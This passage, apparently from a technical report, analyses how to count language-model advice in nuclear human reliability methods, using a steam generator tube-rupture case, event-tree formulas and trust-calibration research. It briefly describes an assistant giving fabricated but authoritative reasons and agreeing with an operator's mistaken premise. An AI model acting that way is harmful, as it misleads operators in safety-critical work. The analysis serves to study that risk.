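| No assistant | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Correct reply | 0.01 | 0.001, if it resolves the conflict |
| Wrong reply that the operator suspects | No separate level | 0.15 |
| Wrong reply, rated as misleading | 1 | 0.37 |

The methods differ most in how much good advice lowers the human error probability (HEP). SPAR-H halves it, while IDHEAS-ECA divides it by 100. Nobody has shown that either figure holds for advice from a language model, and using the larger reduction would require evidence that operators can read and understand the reply in time.

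The other obvious candidate is the factor for system and I&C (instrumentation and control) transparency. Two of its attributes could describe a language model: the system is too complex or opaque for personnel to predict its behaviour, and its failure modes are not transparent to them. Each has a weight of 2, which applies only to understanding. Adding one attribute raises the probability from 0.37 to 0.74. Adding both gives 1.11, which exceeds 1, so the analyst would have to cap the result or drop an attribute. There is a good argument for dropping both, since the reply misleads the operator largely because its failure is hidden, and the base factor already counts that.

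The remaining transparency attributes fit less well. The attribute for a system that "does not behave as intended under special conditions" could describe a language model faced with an unusual accident, but its weight of 1.1 is only a placeholder. The attribute for a system that fails to reset has no counterpart in a question-and-answer assistant.

It is also unclear whether the transparency factor applies to an advisory tool. The NRC defines the factor in terms of the design logic of the plant's systems and instruments. For actions in the main control room, its worksheet includes a sentence analysts may use to rate transparency as "no impact", because training should make the systems transparent to operators. The worksheet has similar sentences for the interface and for training. An analyst who accepted all three in the tube-rupture case would rate those factors without considering the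 assistant.

Several attributes elsewhere in the method come close to the problems of AI advice:

| Attribute | Published value | Functions | Fit with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a wrong strategy, or a mismatched mental model | Base HEP 0.026 | Understanding, decision-making | Partial: nothing in it refers to a preference that the advice created |
| No guidance to seek confirming data when data may mislead | Weight 30 | Understanding, decision-making | Good, if the plant has no procedure for checking replies |
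| Not trained to seek confirmation when dismissing critical data | Weight 10 | Understanding, decision-making | Good, if the operator dismisses a panel reading because of the reply |
| Inadequate training in the limits and failure modes of information sources | Weight 14 | Detection | Close to AI literacy, but has no weight for understanding |
| Unclear division of work between human and automation | Weight 9 | Action execution | Weak, because the assistant affects diagnosis |

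With every base factor at "no impact", the attribute for missing guidance raises the probability of failed understanding thirtyfold, from 0.001 to 0.03. Combined with the misleading reply and the stuck valve, it gives 0.37 × 30, or about 11, although a probability can't exceed 1. The formula therefore fails in the situation that worries people about AI advice, where the information is wrong and nothing prompts the operator to check it.

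The attribute in the table's fourth row only partly matches language-model advice. The NRC gives it a weight only for detection, but an operator who does not know how a language model fails is most likely to go wrong when interpreting its reply. No attribute covers how persuasive a reply is, or how a long run of correct replies affects the operator's next check. The manual's values come from general human error data, and the NRC completed it in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so none of its numbers were derived for language-model advice.

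### Adding failure modes instead of factors

Hildebrandt's alternative is to describe new ways of failing. The wiki page *IDHEAS-ECA* lists four cognitive failure modes and assigns each to a function:

- **Automation bias, in decision-making.** The operator follows a wrong recommendation without evaluating it independently.
- **Alert fatigue, in detection.** After many low-value messages, the operator stops paying attention to the AI system and misses a real alert.
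- **Mode confusion, in understanding.** The operator misjudges the system's operating mode, its confidence or the context it is working from.
- **Reconciliation failure, in teamwork.** The operator and the AI system disagree, and the operator accepts or dismisses the advice without investigating.

These descriptions are useful for finding problems. An analyst considering mode confusion, for example, would ask whether the operator thinks the assistant receives live plant data when it receives only the typed question. The descriptions are less convincing as additions to the method. In IDHEAS-ECA, a cognitive failure mode is the failure of a whole function. The NRC already divides each function into smaller steps, such as choosing which sources to attend to or fitting data to a mental model, and Hildebrandt's four failures mostly belong at that finer level. They describe how detection or understanding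 fails when an AI system is present, which is roughly what one would expect from Bye's argument.

Two of the assignments also conflict with the NRC's definitions. Analysts assess decision-making assuming that the operator has already understood the situation correctly. An operator who believes a wrong diagnosis has not understood it, so automation bias in the tube-rupture case is a failure of understanding. Reconciliation failure is also a failure of understanding, because the NRC lists resolving conflicts in information among the activities of understanding. The two failure modes overlap when an operator settles a disagreement by blindly accepting the advice, which is automation bias. An analyst who gave them separate probabilities would count the same mistake twice in the HEP.

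Alert fatigue belongs in detection, but it can occur only if the assistant sends messages unasked. In the running case the operator types the question, so alert fatigue cannot occur unless designers add automatic alerts. The existing attribute for competing signals covers part of this failure. Its base HEP rises from 0.003 for fewer than seven signals to 0.3 for more than twenty. However, the attribute counts the signals present during the task, so it would not reflect an operator's habit, learned over several months, of ignoring the channel.

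Another wiki page, *Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes three new human failure events: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice, and failing to detect a hallucination. But each is a way the existing event, failure to identify the damaged steam generator, can occur. The proposed events also overlap, since an operator who misses a hallucination and acts on it has followed incorrect advice.

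#### Does "teamwork" extend to an assistant?

The fifth function in IDHEAS-ECA, "teamwork", covers only coordination between separate teams. The NRC assigns supervision and peer checking within a crew to the other four functions. An assistant that answers one operator's questions at the panels is much closer to a crew member than to a separate team, so an analyst would have to assess it under those four. The key finding of *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, that the teamwork function gives AI systems a natural place in IDHEAS-ECA, therefore does not hold for this kind of assistant.

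An AI system run by a remote expert centre could be an exception, but the fifth function, interteam coordination, would still miss the main danger. Analysts apply it assuming that the people and teams involved have carried out the other functions correctly, and a centre that sends a wrong diagnosis has not done so. The factor for unreliable information also has no numerical value for interteam coordination. The closest existing fit for an AI "team member" is the factor for teamwork and organisation. Its weight of 2 for an inadequate team, including one with knowledge gaps or little practice together, came from studies of people.

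The wiki also gives the wrong report number for IDHEAS-ECA, which is NUREG-2256. It cites NUREG-2199, which the NRC used in March 2017 for an earlier IDHEAS method that covers internal events at plants operating at power. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021), which sets out the general methodology behind IDHEAS-ECA, is NUREG-2198. Hildebrandt and Arigi cite the correct report and name the fifth function correctly in their paper on tube-rupture scenarios, so the wiki may have introduced the errors when summarising *Report 5*.

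### How many factors a method needs

The dispute over AI factors repeats an older one about how many factors HRA needs. Boring (2010), in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, found that methods used from one factor to more than fifty. SPAR-H grew from six factors to eight during its development, and some people had already recommended a ninth. Boring thought it unclear how much the longer lists had improved the quality of HRA.

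He took up William Galyean's 2006 proposal that three factors are enough: the individual, the organisation and the environment. With so few factors, it should be possible to define them without overlap, so that analysts cannot count the same effect twice.

Boring checked whether existing factors overlap by looking at SPAR-H ratings for 651 subtasks from 82 incident reports by US nuclear plants. For diagnosis, ratings of available time and stress correlated at 0.67, and ratings of training and work processes at 0.55. He treats the data only as an example, because the plants wrote the reports themselves and often gave little detail about human performance. The correlations also don't prove double counting, since a shortage of time causes stress. But an analyst who sees both in a report will struggle to say how much each contributed to the error.

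Boring still saw uses for a list of more than three factors. A long list helps analysts identify possible errors, and it helps designers, who learn little from being told that a new control room degrades the "environment". He thought a long list can narrow the uncertainty in an HEP only if its multipliers come from human performance data. Without such data, the detailed estimate is no more accurate than a rough screening value.

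Boring also shows how a single factor can be split. In earlier work, he and his colleagues turned nine usability rules, including "simple and natural dialog" and "speak the users' language", into factors for assessing software. Each factor had five levels, with multipliers from 10 down to 0.1. Boring says the multipliers came from SPAR-H's interface factor, but they do not match that factor's published values of 50, 10, 1 and 0.5. He also says nobody had validated them.

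A longer list can make an estimate worse, as the nine rules could in the tube-rupture case. None of them concerns whether the content is true, so a fluent reply that names the wrong steam generator could score "good" on both natural dialogue and the user's language. Each rating has a multiplier of 0.2, so together they would cut the HEP to a twenty-fifth of its value.

Boring distinguishes finding errors from calculating their probability, and the AI proposals could help with each in a different way. An analyst looking for what could go wrong can use Hildebrandt's four failures as prompts, without multipliers. For calculating probabilities, the gaps in IDHEAS-ECA are small enough to fill with new attributes under existing factors. The training attribute on information sources could have a weight for understanding, and the interface factor could have an attribute for advice that is hard to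 check. Analysts could use the NRC's provisional weights of 1.1 and 1.2 until someone measures error rates.

SPAR-H is harder to repair in this way because its factors are not divided into attributes. A ninth factor for AI would at least let analysts rate the assistant separately from the panels, but no data would support its multipliers, and it could overlap with the interface, complexity and training ratings. Until such data exist, it is safer to analyse correct and wrong advice as two cases, each with its own ratings under the eight existing factors. The analyst then needs an estimate of how often the advice is wrong.

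## Accuracy of the advice

An analyst who has rated correct and wrong advice separately can combine the two results by weighting each by how often that kind of advice occurs. Suppose the assistant in the tube-rupture case gives a wrong reply 5% of the time. Under IDHEAS-ECA, the probability of failed understanding was 0.001 with a correct reply and 0.37 with a wrong one. The weighted value is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.37, or about 0.019, compared with 0.1 without the assistant. Under SPAR-H, the HEP was 0.01 with a correct reply and 1 with a wrong one. The weighted value is about 0.06, compared with 0.02 without the assistant.

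The same assistant cuts the error probability to a fifth under IDHEAS-ECA and triples it under SPAR-H. It stops reducing the error probability once 27% of its replies are wrong under IDHEAS-ECA, but once only 1% are wrong under SPAR-H. In both methods, the analyst has to know what the error rate refers to and where in the analysis it belongs.

### An average and a single answer

Hildebrandt uses two terms for accuracy. *Performance Shaping Factors* defines "AI system reliability" as the probability that the advice is correct for a specific type of task. It varies with the subject, the complexity of the task and the source material the assistant can draw on. *Report 5* uses "AI recommendation correctness", which the wiki does not define further.

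Reliability is an average over many replies, so an assistant with 95% reliability can still give an incorrect one, for example by failing to identify the damaged steam generator. The operator cannot tell from the screen whether a particular reply is correct.

Average accuracy also depends on the questions asked. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices that used 64 listings, selected so that advice from the language model GPT-5.1 was right on exactly 75% of them. A different selection would have produced a different figure for the same model. Three car experts had to decide the right answer for each listing. To measure accuracy, a plant would likewise need simulated events with known causes and a rule for marking the replies.

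Free-text advice is harder to mark as right or wrong than prices are. A reply may give the right steam generator but the wrong setpoint. One workable rule is to count a reply as wrong if acting on it would cause the human failure event. Under this rule, a vague reply is neither right nor wrong, but it leaves the operator with the original problem and less time to solve it. Hildebrandt also considers vague advice less dangerous than specific but wrong advice.

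He writes that operating experience cannot supply failure rates for an AI system as it does for equipment. Simulated events could fill part of this gap if the plant tests the AI with the same model version and the same documents that operators will use. If an assistant answered 59 independent test questions without a mistake, an analyst could be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1% would take 299 questions without a mistake.

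Even a well-measured average can mislead. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled specialists who read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious features. The tool uses pattern recognition, not generative AI. For each class of X-ray, they calculated

P(reader fails) = P(tool right) × P(reader fails, given tool right) + P(tool wrong) × P(reader fails, given tool wrong)

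Failure here means missing a cancer. The numbers are illustrative, though the researchers consider their orders of magnitude realistic. In everyday screening, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. A miss by the tool raises the reader's failure probability from 0.14 to 0.18 on easy cases and from 0.4 to 0.9 on difficult ones. The reader's overall failure probability is 0.189.

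Strigini and colleagues then cut the tool's misses tenfold on easy and difficult cases separately. Improving the tool on easy cases lowers the readers' failure probability to 0.187, while improving it on difficult cases lowers that probability to 0.171. However, the tool improved on easy cases misses 4.7% of all cancers, compared with 6.7% for the tool improved on difficult cases. A buyer who compared the tools by average accuracy would therefore choose the one with which readers fail more often.

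The error rate of the advice should therefore come from the same task and context as the human error probability. For the tube rupture, it should be measured on replies about ruptures with a stuck valve and conflicting readings. Most tube ruptures are simpler, so an average over all of them would probably understate the error rate.

### A factor or an event

To choose a level for a performance shaping factor, the analyst has to know or assume the state of the condition it describes. But whether the AI's reply will be correct has not been determined when the operator types the question. In that respect, an incorrect reply resembles an equipment failure, which analysts include in the risk model as an event with its own probability. They then estimate how likely the operator is to err if the equipment has failed.

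Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, write that the earlier event in a dependency is usually a hardware failure or a human failure. A wrong reply from the AI could also be treated as the earlier event. "Recommendation correctness" would then be the event, "AI system reliability" would give its probability, and neither would be a performance shaping factor.

The Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* page treats wrong advice as an error-forcing context. The advice appears authoritative, may come with detailed but fabricated reasons, and may confirm a mistake the operator has already made. The analyst looks for plant conditions that would lead the assistant to give wrong advice, and for reasons an operator would follow it. This search is compatible with treating wrong advice as an event. It identifies the scenarios in which the event is likely, which helps the analyst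 avoid using one error rate for all scenarios.

A better argument for keeping reliability as a factor is that people adapt to it, as the experts in Stein's evidence did when they verified less. But people respond to the accuracy they have experienced or heard about, not to whether the current reply is correct. Bye similarly distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, which a user can place in a system that gives wrong answers. Past accuracy can therefore affect how much operators trust advice and so how often they follow it, but this does not justify a separate multiplier on the HEP.

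### The four branches with numbers

Four quantities are enough to put numbers on the four paths of Hildebrandt's event tree:

- q is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- f is the chance that the operator follows wrong advice.
- r is the chance that the operator rejects right advice.
- h is the unassisted HEP.

The example assumes that following correct advice never leads to an error and that rejecting any advice returns the operator to h. All values are illustrative, with q = 0.05, f = 0.4 and r = 0.1.

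| Branch | Probability of branch | Chance of failure on it | Contribution if h = 0.01 | Contribution if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 0.855 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right advice, overridden | 0.095 | h | 0.00095 | 0.0095 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 0.03 | h | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Assisted HEP | | | about 0.021 | about 0.033 |

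As a formula,

assisted HEP = (1 − q) × r × h + q × [f + (1 − f) × h]

The last branch differs from Hildebrandt's approach, which counts overriding wrong advice as a success. That is correct when there are only two possible answers, as in the study by Mishra and colleagues, where participants judged prices as reasonable or overpriced and rejecting the wrong answer left only the right one. An operator who rejects advice naming the wrong steam generator still has to find the damaged one, and fails with probability h.

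Hildebrandt's "automation bias" factor is also narrower than f because it covers only advice that operators follow unchecked. Some operators will check a wrong reply against the panels and still accept it. These cases count toward f too, so an analyst who used only the automation bias figure would underestimate the assisted HEP.

### Why one multiplier is not enough

At h = 0.01 the assistant makes failure about twice as likely. At h = 0.1 it reduces the failure probability to about a third. Neither the assistant nor the operator's response to it has changed, only the difficulty of the task. Separating the part of the formula that depends on h shows why:

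assisted HEP = qf + h × [(1 − q) × r + q × (1 − f)] = 0.02 + 0.125h

The 0.02 comes from wrong advice that the operator follows, and skill at the unassisted task does not reduce it. The second part is the benefit, because the operator's own errors now count for only an eighth of what they did. This benefit outweighs the added 0.02 for hard tasks but not for easy ones, where there are few errors to remove. The two effects balance when h is about 0.023.

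| Unassisted HEP | Assisted HEP | Multiplier this implies | Highest q at which the assistant does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 1.1 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 20% |

An "AI reliability" multiplier in SPAR-H, as the wiki's *SPAR-H* page proposes, would need a different value in every row. A weight in IDHEAS-ECA has the same problem because it also scales a starting probability. The base factors in IDHEAS-ECA fit better because they approximately add when the probabilities are small. An analyst could enter the 0.02 as one base HEP, but would still have to reduce the others to credit good advice.

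In the running case, the two estimates of the unassisted HEP fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. SPAR-H gave 0.02 for the diagnosis, and IDHEAS-ECA gave 0.1 for failed understanding. With the same q, f and r, the assistant does slight harm if the SPAR-H estimate is right and a lot of good if the IDHEAS-ECA estimate is right. An analyst who knows everything about the assistant can therefore still misjudge whether it helps, because the operator's performance without it is uncertain.

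Hildebrandt's sensitivity analysis found that small changes in assumed reliability produce large changes in risk, and the same is true of the formula. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 94% increases wrong replies by a fifth and, at h = 0.01, raises the assisted HEP from 0.021 to 0.025.

#### How far to trust the formula

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes a judgment and then sees the AI's answer. If the two agree, the person keeps the judgment. If they disagree, the person either keeps it or switches to the AI's answer. Subtracting the resulting accuracy from 1 gives the formula above. The paper's rates of following advice cover only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first judgment, so an analyst should not replace them with rates from a trial that also counts advice the person already agreed with.

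Berger and colleagues used the model to predict whether AI advice would be more accurate than having a second person settle disagreements between a human and an AI. The model was correct in 37 of 41 comparisons, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. Since its rates came from the same datasets as the comparisons, the result supports the structure of the formula more than its ability to forecast a new case.

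*When not to help* (2025) makes the same two assumptions about following and ignoring advice but treats the advice as error-free. With q = 0, the assisted HEP is r × h, so an assistant could never do harm.

Strigini and colleagues dispute the assumption that an operator who rejects advice has the same failure probability, h, as one working without it. They point out that nobody has shown that a person given wrong advice performs as well as one given none, and that a tool can distract users even when they ignore it. In the tube-rupture case, an operator who spends three of the fifteen minutes on a reply and then rejects it has less time for the panels. If the lost time doubled the failure probability on the two override branches, the assisted HEP would rise from 0.033 to 0.045 at h = 0.1, but only from 0.021 to 0.023 at h = 0.01. The assumption therefore matters more for hard tasks, where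 the assistant looks most useful.

Using an average error rate can do more damage. Suppose 10% of tube ruptures involve conflicting readings. In those, the assistant is wrong 32% of the time and operators follow 85% of its wrong replies. In the rest, the figures are 2% and 35%. The averages are still q = 0.05 and f = 0.4. But for a rupture with a stuck valve and an h of 0.1, the assisted HEP is

0.68 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.32 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.28

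This is nearly three times the unassisted value, although the averages suggested a reduction to a third of it. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern is plausible because readings that cause the assistant to make mistakes may also make those mistakes harder to spot.

### Counting accuracy twice

*Report 5* treats correctness both as a factor and as a branch, so an analyst who follows it could count wrong advice twice. In the example with h = 0.01, the branches already raise the HEP to 0.021. If the analyst then doubles the result because the advice is "unreliable", the HEP becomes 0.043.

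The size of the mistake depends on which probability the analyst multiplies. Doubling only h, the operator's failure probability on the override branches, gives about 0.023, a difference that a reviewer could easily miss. Doubling f gives 0.041. An analyst who already has a branch for accuracy should leave out any accuracy multiplier.

An analyst can legitimately change f to account for what operators know of the system's record, provided the analyst has a reason for the new value. *IDHEAS-ECA* may be referring to this effect when it describes AI reliability as a factor that affects automation bias. The effect can cancel an improvement in the assistant. If q fell from 0.05 to 0.025 and operators became so confident that f rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the contribution from wrong advice would stay at 0.02. Strigini and colleagues raise the same possibility for X-ray readers, but add that readers may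 see too few missed cancers to notice that the tool has improved.

Bye suggests the reverse, which he calls a wild idea. A system could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. If the planted errors tripled q to 0.15, f would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.13 to keep the contribution from wrong advice the same. The idea is easier to defend for training, or if the system reveals each planted error before anyone acts on it.

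### Dependency between three things

The formula covers one task in isolation, but an operator may have already made a mistake before consulting the assistant. Suppose the operator has not noticed that the dump valve is stuck open and takes the falling pressure on that steam line as a sign of the rupture. The operator then asks the assistant why this steam generator is losing pressure "after the rupture". Hildebrandt thought SPAR-H could not handle this case, which the wiki calls a three-way dependency between the earlier mistake, the assistant's reply and the operator's response.

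SPAR-H uses THERP's five levels of dependency, which are zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Each level has a formula that adjusts the HEP of the later action. An HEP of 0.01 stays the same at zero dependency and becomes about 0.06, 0.15, 0.5 and 1 at the other levels. To choose a level, the analyst considers whether the two actions involve the same crew, are close in time, take place in the same location and have additional cues between them, but not whether those cues are accurate.

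The accuracy of advice matters because it can affect the dependency between human failure events, which Whaley and Kelly trace to a mistaken mindset that persists from one action to the next. In their account, new information from any source can break this mindset, but only if it changes the operator's understanding. Information that the operator explains away has no effect, and misleading feedback can reinforce the mindset. A correct reply that the operator accepts could therefore reduce the dependency to zero, while a dismissed reply would leave it unchanged and a wrong reply that fits the mistake would strengthen it. SPAR-H assigns only one dependency level to the pair of human actions, so it cannot represent all three outcomes.

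Their example comes from a pressurised water reactor during shutdown, where a relief valve stuck open and drained about 2,000 gallons of coolant. In the risk analysis, operators who disbelieve the falling coolant level later face failing pumps and new alarms. Whaley and Kelly consider those cues strong enough to make the operators reassess, so they set the dependency to zero. That judgment would no longer hold if an assistant attributed the alarms to an instrument fault and the crew believed it.

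An illustrative calculation shows how badly the five levels fit. The unassisted HEP is 0.01 if the operator noticed the stuck valve. If not, high dependency raises it to 0.505. An operator with a mistaken diagnosis is more likely to reject a correct reply that contradicts it (r = 0.5) and to follow a wrong one that supports it (f = 0.9). With q still at 0.05, the assisted HEP is about 0.29, which lies between the moderate and high levels. If the mistaken premise in the operator's question raises q to 0.3, because the model tends to agree with its user, the assisted HEP is 0.46 and most of the assistant's benefit is lost.

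*PSA Integration* attributes the difficulty partly to the operator and the AI being neither independent nor completely dependent. SPAR-H already allows for this, with three dependence levels between those extremes. Herberger and Boring criticise THERP's fixed steps for failing to cover the range of possible dependence consistently, but finer steps would not remove the difficulty, because the analyst needs separate values for right and wrong advice.

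An event tree with two outcomes each for the earlier action, the advice and the operator's response has eight paths, and each path needs only one conditional HEP. The limitation that the wiki calls fundamental is therefore in SPAR-H's dependency table, not in the risk model around it. However, analysts would have to make eight estimates where they now make one adjustment, and nobody has data for most of them.

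According to *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, IDHEAS-ECA can partly handle the three-way dependency, and ATHEANA can handle it fully. ATHEANA does this by finding the dangerous combinations, but it does not produce precise HEPs. The NRC's dependency model for the IDHEAS methods examines how the failure of one human action changes the context of later ones. Wrong advice would count as such a change, but the analyst would still have to add a branch for whether the advice is wrong.

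An analyst can also count accuracy twice when adjusting for dependency. Whaley and Kelly advise against adjusting for dependency when the performance shaping factors already account for its cause. An analyst who has rated the interface as misleading because of a wrong reply should not also raise the dependency level for misleading feedback.

### Screening with pessimistic values

The table applies Hildebrandt's bounding approach to the example, with pessimistic values for reliability and automation bias and with r still at 0.1.

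| Assumed values | Assisted HEP if h = 0.01 | Assisted HEP if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05, f = 0.4 (original) | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| q = 0.1, f = 0.8 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| q = 0.2, f = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The assistant fails for the easier task under every set of values. For the harder task, it passes narrowly under the moderately pessimistic values and fails under the most pessimistic ones. Hildebrandt gives no rule for choosing how pessimistic the values should be.

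His recommendation also leaves out r, the rate at which operators reject right advice. In the middle row, increasing r from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the assisted HEP for the harder task from 0.091 to 0.109, and the assistant no longer passes. If operators reject all right advice, no assistant can pass, however accurate. Assuming the worst for both f and r would be odd, though, because operators who accept nearly all wrong advice are unlikely to reject much right advice.

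HRA analysts often choose a high HEP to be on the safe side, but in this comparison a high h makes the assistant look better. The test is therefore conservative only if h is at the low end of its plausible range. In the middle row, rounding an uncertain h up from 0.01 to 0.1 would turn a failure into a pass.

One version of the test needs less guesswork. If the analyst assumes that operators follow every wrong reply (f = 1), the assistant passes only when

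q < h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × h)

With r = 0.1, the limit is about 9% for h = 0.1 and 0.9% for h = 0.01, so the assistant has to be wrong slightly less often than the operator would be alone. A plant could check this without measuring automation bias. To show it with 95% confidence, the plant would need the assistant to answer 32 independent test questions without a mistake for the harder task (h = 0.1), or about 330 for the easier one. The questions would have to come from the analyzed scenario and include the stuck valve and the misleading wording a confused operator might use.

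An assistant that fails this test is not necessarily harmful, because real operators will catch some of its mistakes. Taking credit for this requires evidence about f.

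## Operator AI literacy and trust in the advice

A plant could estimate f, the chance that an operator follows wrong advice, by watching operators respond to wrong replies. Most proposals instead name something about the operator that ought to influence f, such as knowledge of AI or trust in it. They tend to mix four things:

| Concept | Meaning | Example in the tube-rupture case |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | General knowledge of how AI works and fails | The operator knows that language models can invent a setpoint |
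| Training on the tool | Knowledge of this particular assistant | The operator knows that it sees only the typed question, not the position of the dump valve |
| Trust | An attitude towards the assistant | The operator expects its diagnosis to be right |
| Reliance | What the operator does with a reply | The operator accepts the steam generator it names |

An operator's AI literacy and general trust in language models can fail to predict whether they accept a particular reply. For example, an operator may know that language models invent facts and distrust them in general, but still accept a reply because eleven of the fifteen minutes available have passed.

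### How the sources define them

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses Long and Magerko's 2020 definition of AI literacy as the competencies people need to understand how AI functions, evaluate it critically and work with it effectively. It also uses a 2021 review by Ng and colleagues, which divides AI literacy into four dimensions: understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating it, and handling its ethical issues. The ability to evaluate a reply is the useful part in a control room, since knowing how to build a model or discuss its fairness would hardly change the HEP.

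None of the published HRA proposals defines AI literacy as a separate factor or gives it levels or multipliers. Skogstad and colleagues come closest. Citing Long and Magerko, they warn that users may expect capabilities an AI system does not have, and they would cover this problem under training. They add that if the system keeps changing, operators have to keep updating what they know about it, which is hard to quantify.

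Cheng and colleagues follow Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. They consider the closest existing factor to be Phoenix's "confidence in information", which is the team's belief that its information is accurate, valid and credible. This factor is a poor substitute because it covers all the team's information at once, although a crew may believe the panels and doubt the assistant. It also describes only the belief, so misplaced confidence in a wrong reply could be rated as high as justified confidence in a right one.

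Hildebrandt's "operator trust calibration" compares the operator's belief about the AI's reliability with its actual reliability. *Performance Shaping Factors* treats a mismatch in either direction as changing the probability that the operator uses or overrides advice correctly. Another page of the Nuclear AI Wiki, *Trust Calibration*, starts from the same definition but then describes calibration in terms of reliance: a well-calibrated operator relies on the AI when it is likely to be right and judges independently when it is not.

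The page also lists "slop-induced disengagement", which resembles alert fatigue, except that the operator stops paying attention to generic replies instead of alerts. It fits neither over-trust nor under-trust. In a record of the operator's decisions it would look the same as distrust, because correct advice goes unused in both cases. The remedy is different, because telling operators that the assistant is usually right would not help if its replies are usually useless.

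### The 2025 review for nuclear plants

In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature to find factors that influence trust in language models at nuclear plants. They have in mind a chat interface for a maintenance tool that diagnoses equipment faults, a less urgent task than responding to a tube rupture. They found 41 human factors papers and sorted them into four groups.

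| Factor | Papers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the model | 21 | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics |
| Performance of the model | 9 | Transparency, personality, human-likeness, reputation |
| Operator skill | 5 | Understanding of the AI system, expertise in the task, individual differences |
| Perceived risk | 6 | Effects of risk on trust, reliance and use |

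The number of papers on a factor does not measure how strongly it affects trust. Yamani and colleagues give no levels or multipliers. They reproduce an equation in which trust depends on the user's general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy the system seems in its context, but the form of the function and the weights of the six attributes of trustworthiness are unknown.

They cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which competence and understanding of the AI system predicted trust, and conclude that operators with more experience of AI are more likely to trust it. This weakens the case that literacy will reduce automation bias, since greater trust is an improvement only for operators who trusted too little before. Perceived risk increased reliance on automation in some studies and reduced its use in others.

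The four factors explain where trust comes from, so an analyst who turned each into a multiplier would double-count, as with Cheng and colleagues' causal chain. The model's real performance is also already included in q, the chance that the advice is wrong.

### Trust as a guide to reliance

A plant could survey its operators' trust in an afternoon, but the answers may only partly predict whether operators follow the advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment with an automated adviser, not a language model, in which participants' rated trust correlated at only 0.45 with how often they complied. Trust therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variance in compliance.

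*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found much higher correlations (0.80 to 0.95) between users' trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer. The two results can both be right because *Adjust for Trust* grouped many interactions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Average trust may help predict average behaviour, but a questionnaire is a weak basis for rating one operator or crew.

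Trust and reliance also respond differently to errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of decisions involving risk or conflicting information. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then measured their behaviour. Stated trust fell modestly, and reliance fell less. A plant that surveyed its operators after the AI gave bad advice might conclude that they had become more careful, even though they were still following its advice almost as often as before.

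The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Participants also corrected fewer when doing so took extra effort, so f depends partly on how much work it takes to check a reply against the panels.

### Why trust calibration cannot be rated like training

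Trust calibration lacks four properties of an operator's training: an analyst can rate training from records, it belongs to the operator alone, more of it is normally better, and it changes slowly.

Calibration is how closely the operator's belief about the assistant's accuracy matches its actual accuracy, so a change in either can affect it. In the earlier invented example, the assistant was wrong in 2% of ordinary ruptures and 32% of those with conflicting readings. An operator who believes it is right nine times in ten would slightly underestimate its accuracy in an ordinary rupture and greatly overestimate it in the one with the stuck valve. A new model version could change the size of both errors even if the operator's belief stayed the same.

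Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires separate evidence of how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes this point but lacked that evidence, so it asked users to judge whether their own trust was appropriate. That method fails where it is needed most, because people who trust a system too much will usually think their trust is justified.

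Operators can also trust the assistant too much or too little, while SPAR-H's levels run from bad to good. A single "poor" level would group operators who accept all advice with those who accept none. The effect of miscalibrated trust also depends on whether the advice is correct. When it is, an operator who trusts the assistant too much does better than a well-calibrated one, so a multiplier above 1 would raise the HEP when it should fall.

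Finally, trust changes with use. Yamani and colleagues describe Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model of trust: a person's general tendency to trust automation, trust that depends on the situation, and trust learned from experience. Only the general tendency is reasonably stable. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly describes users who start with expectations and revise them after conspicuous successes or failures.

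Operators cannot reliably learn from experience how much to trust an assistant that rarely fails. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and each operator consults it 20 times, about 36% of operators will see no wrong replies and 26% will see two or more. Operators with identical training would have good reason to trust it differently. They would also learn from a wrong reply only if they found out it was wrong. Even then, as Fike and colleagues note, people may blame a failure on temporary circumstances and carry on as before.

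### A measure for each direction

A better scale would measure reliance instead of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, considers it appropriate if people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. How often someone agrees with the AI does not show whether they can do this, so the scale needs f for following wrong advice and r for rejecting right advice.

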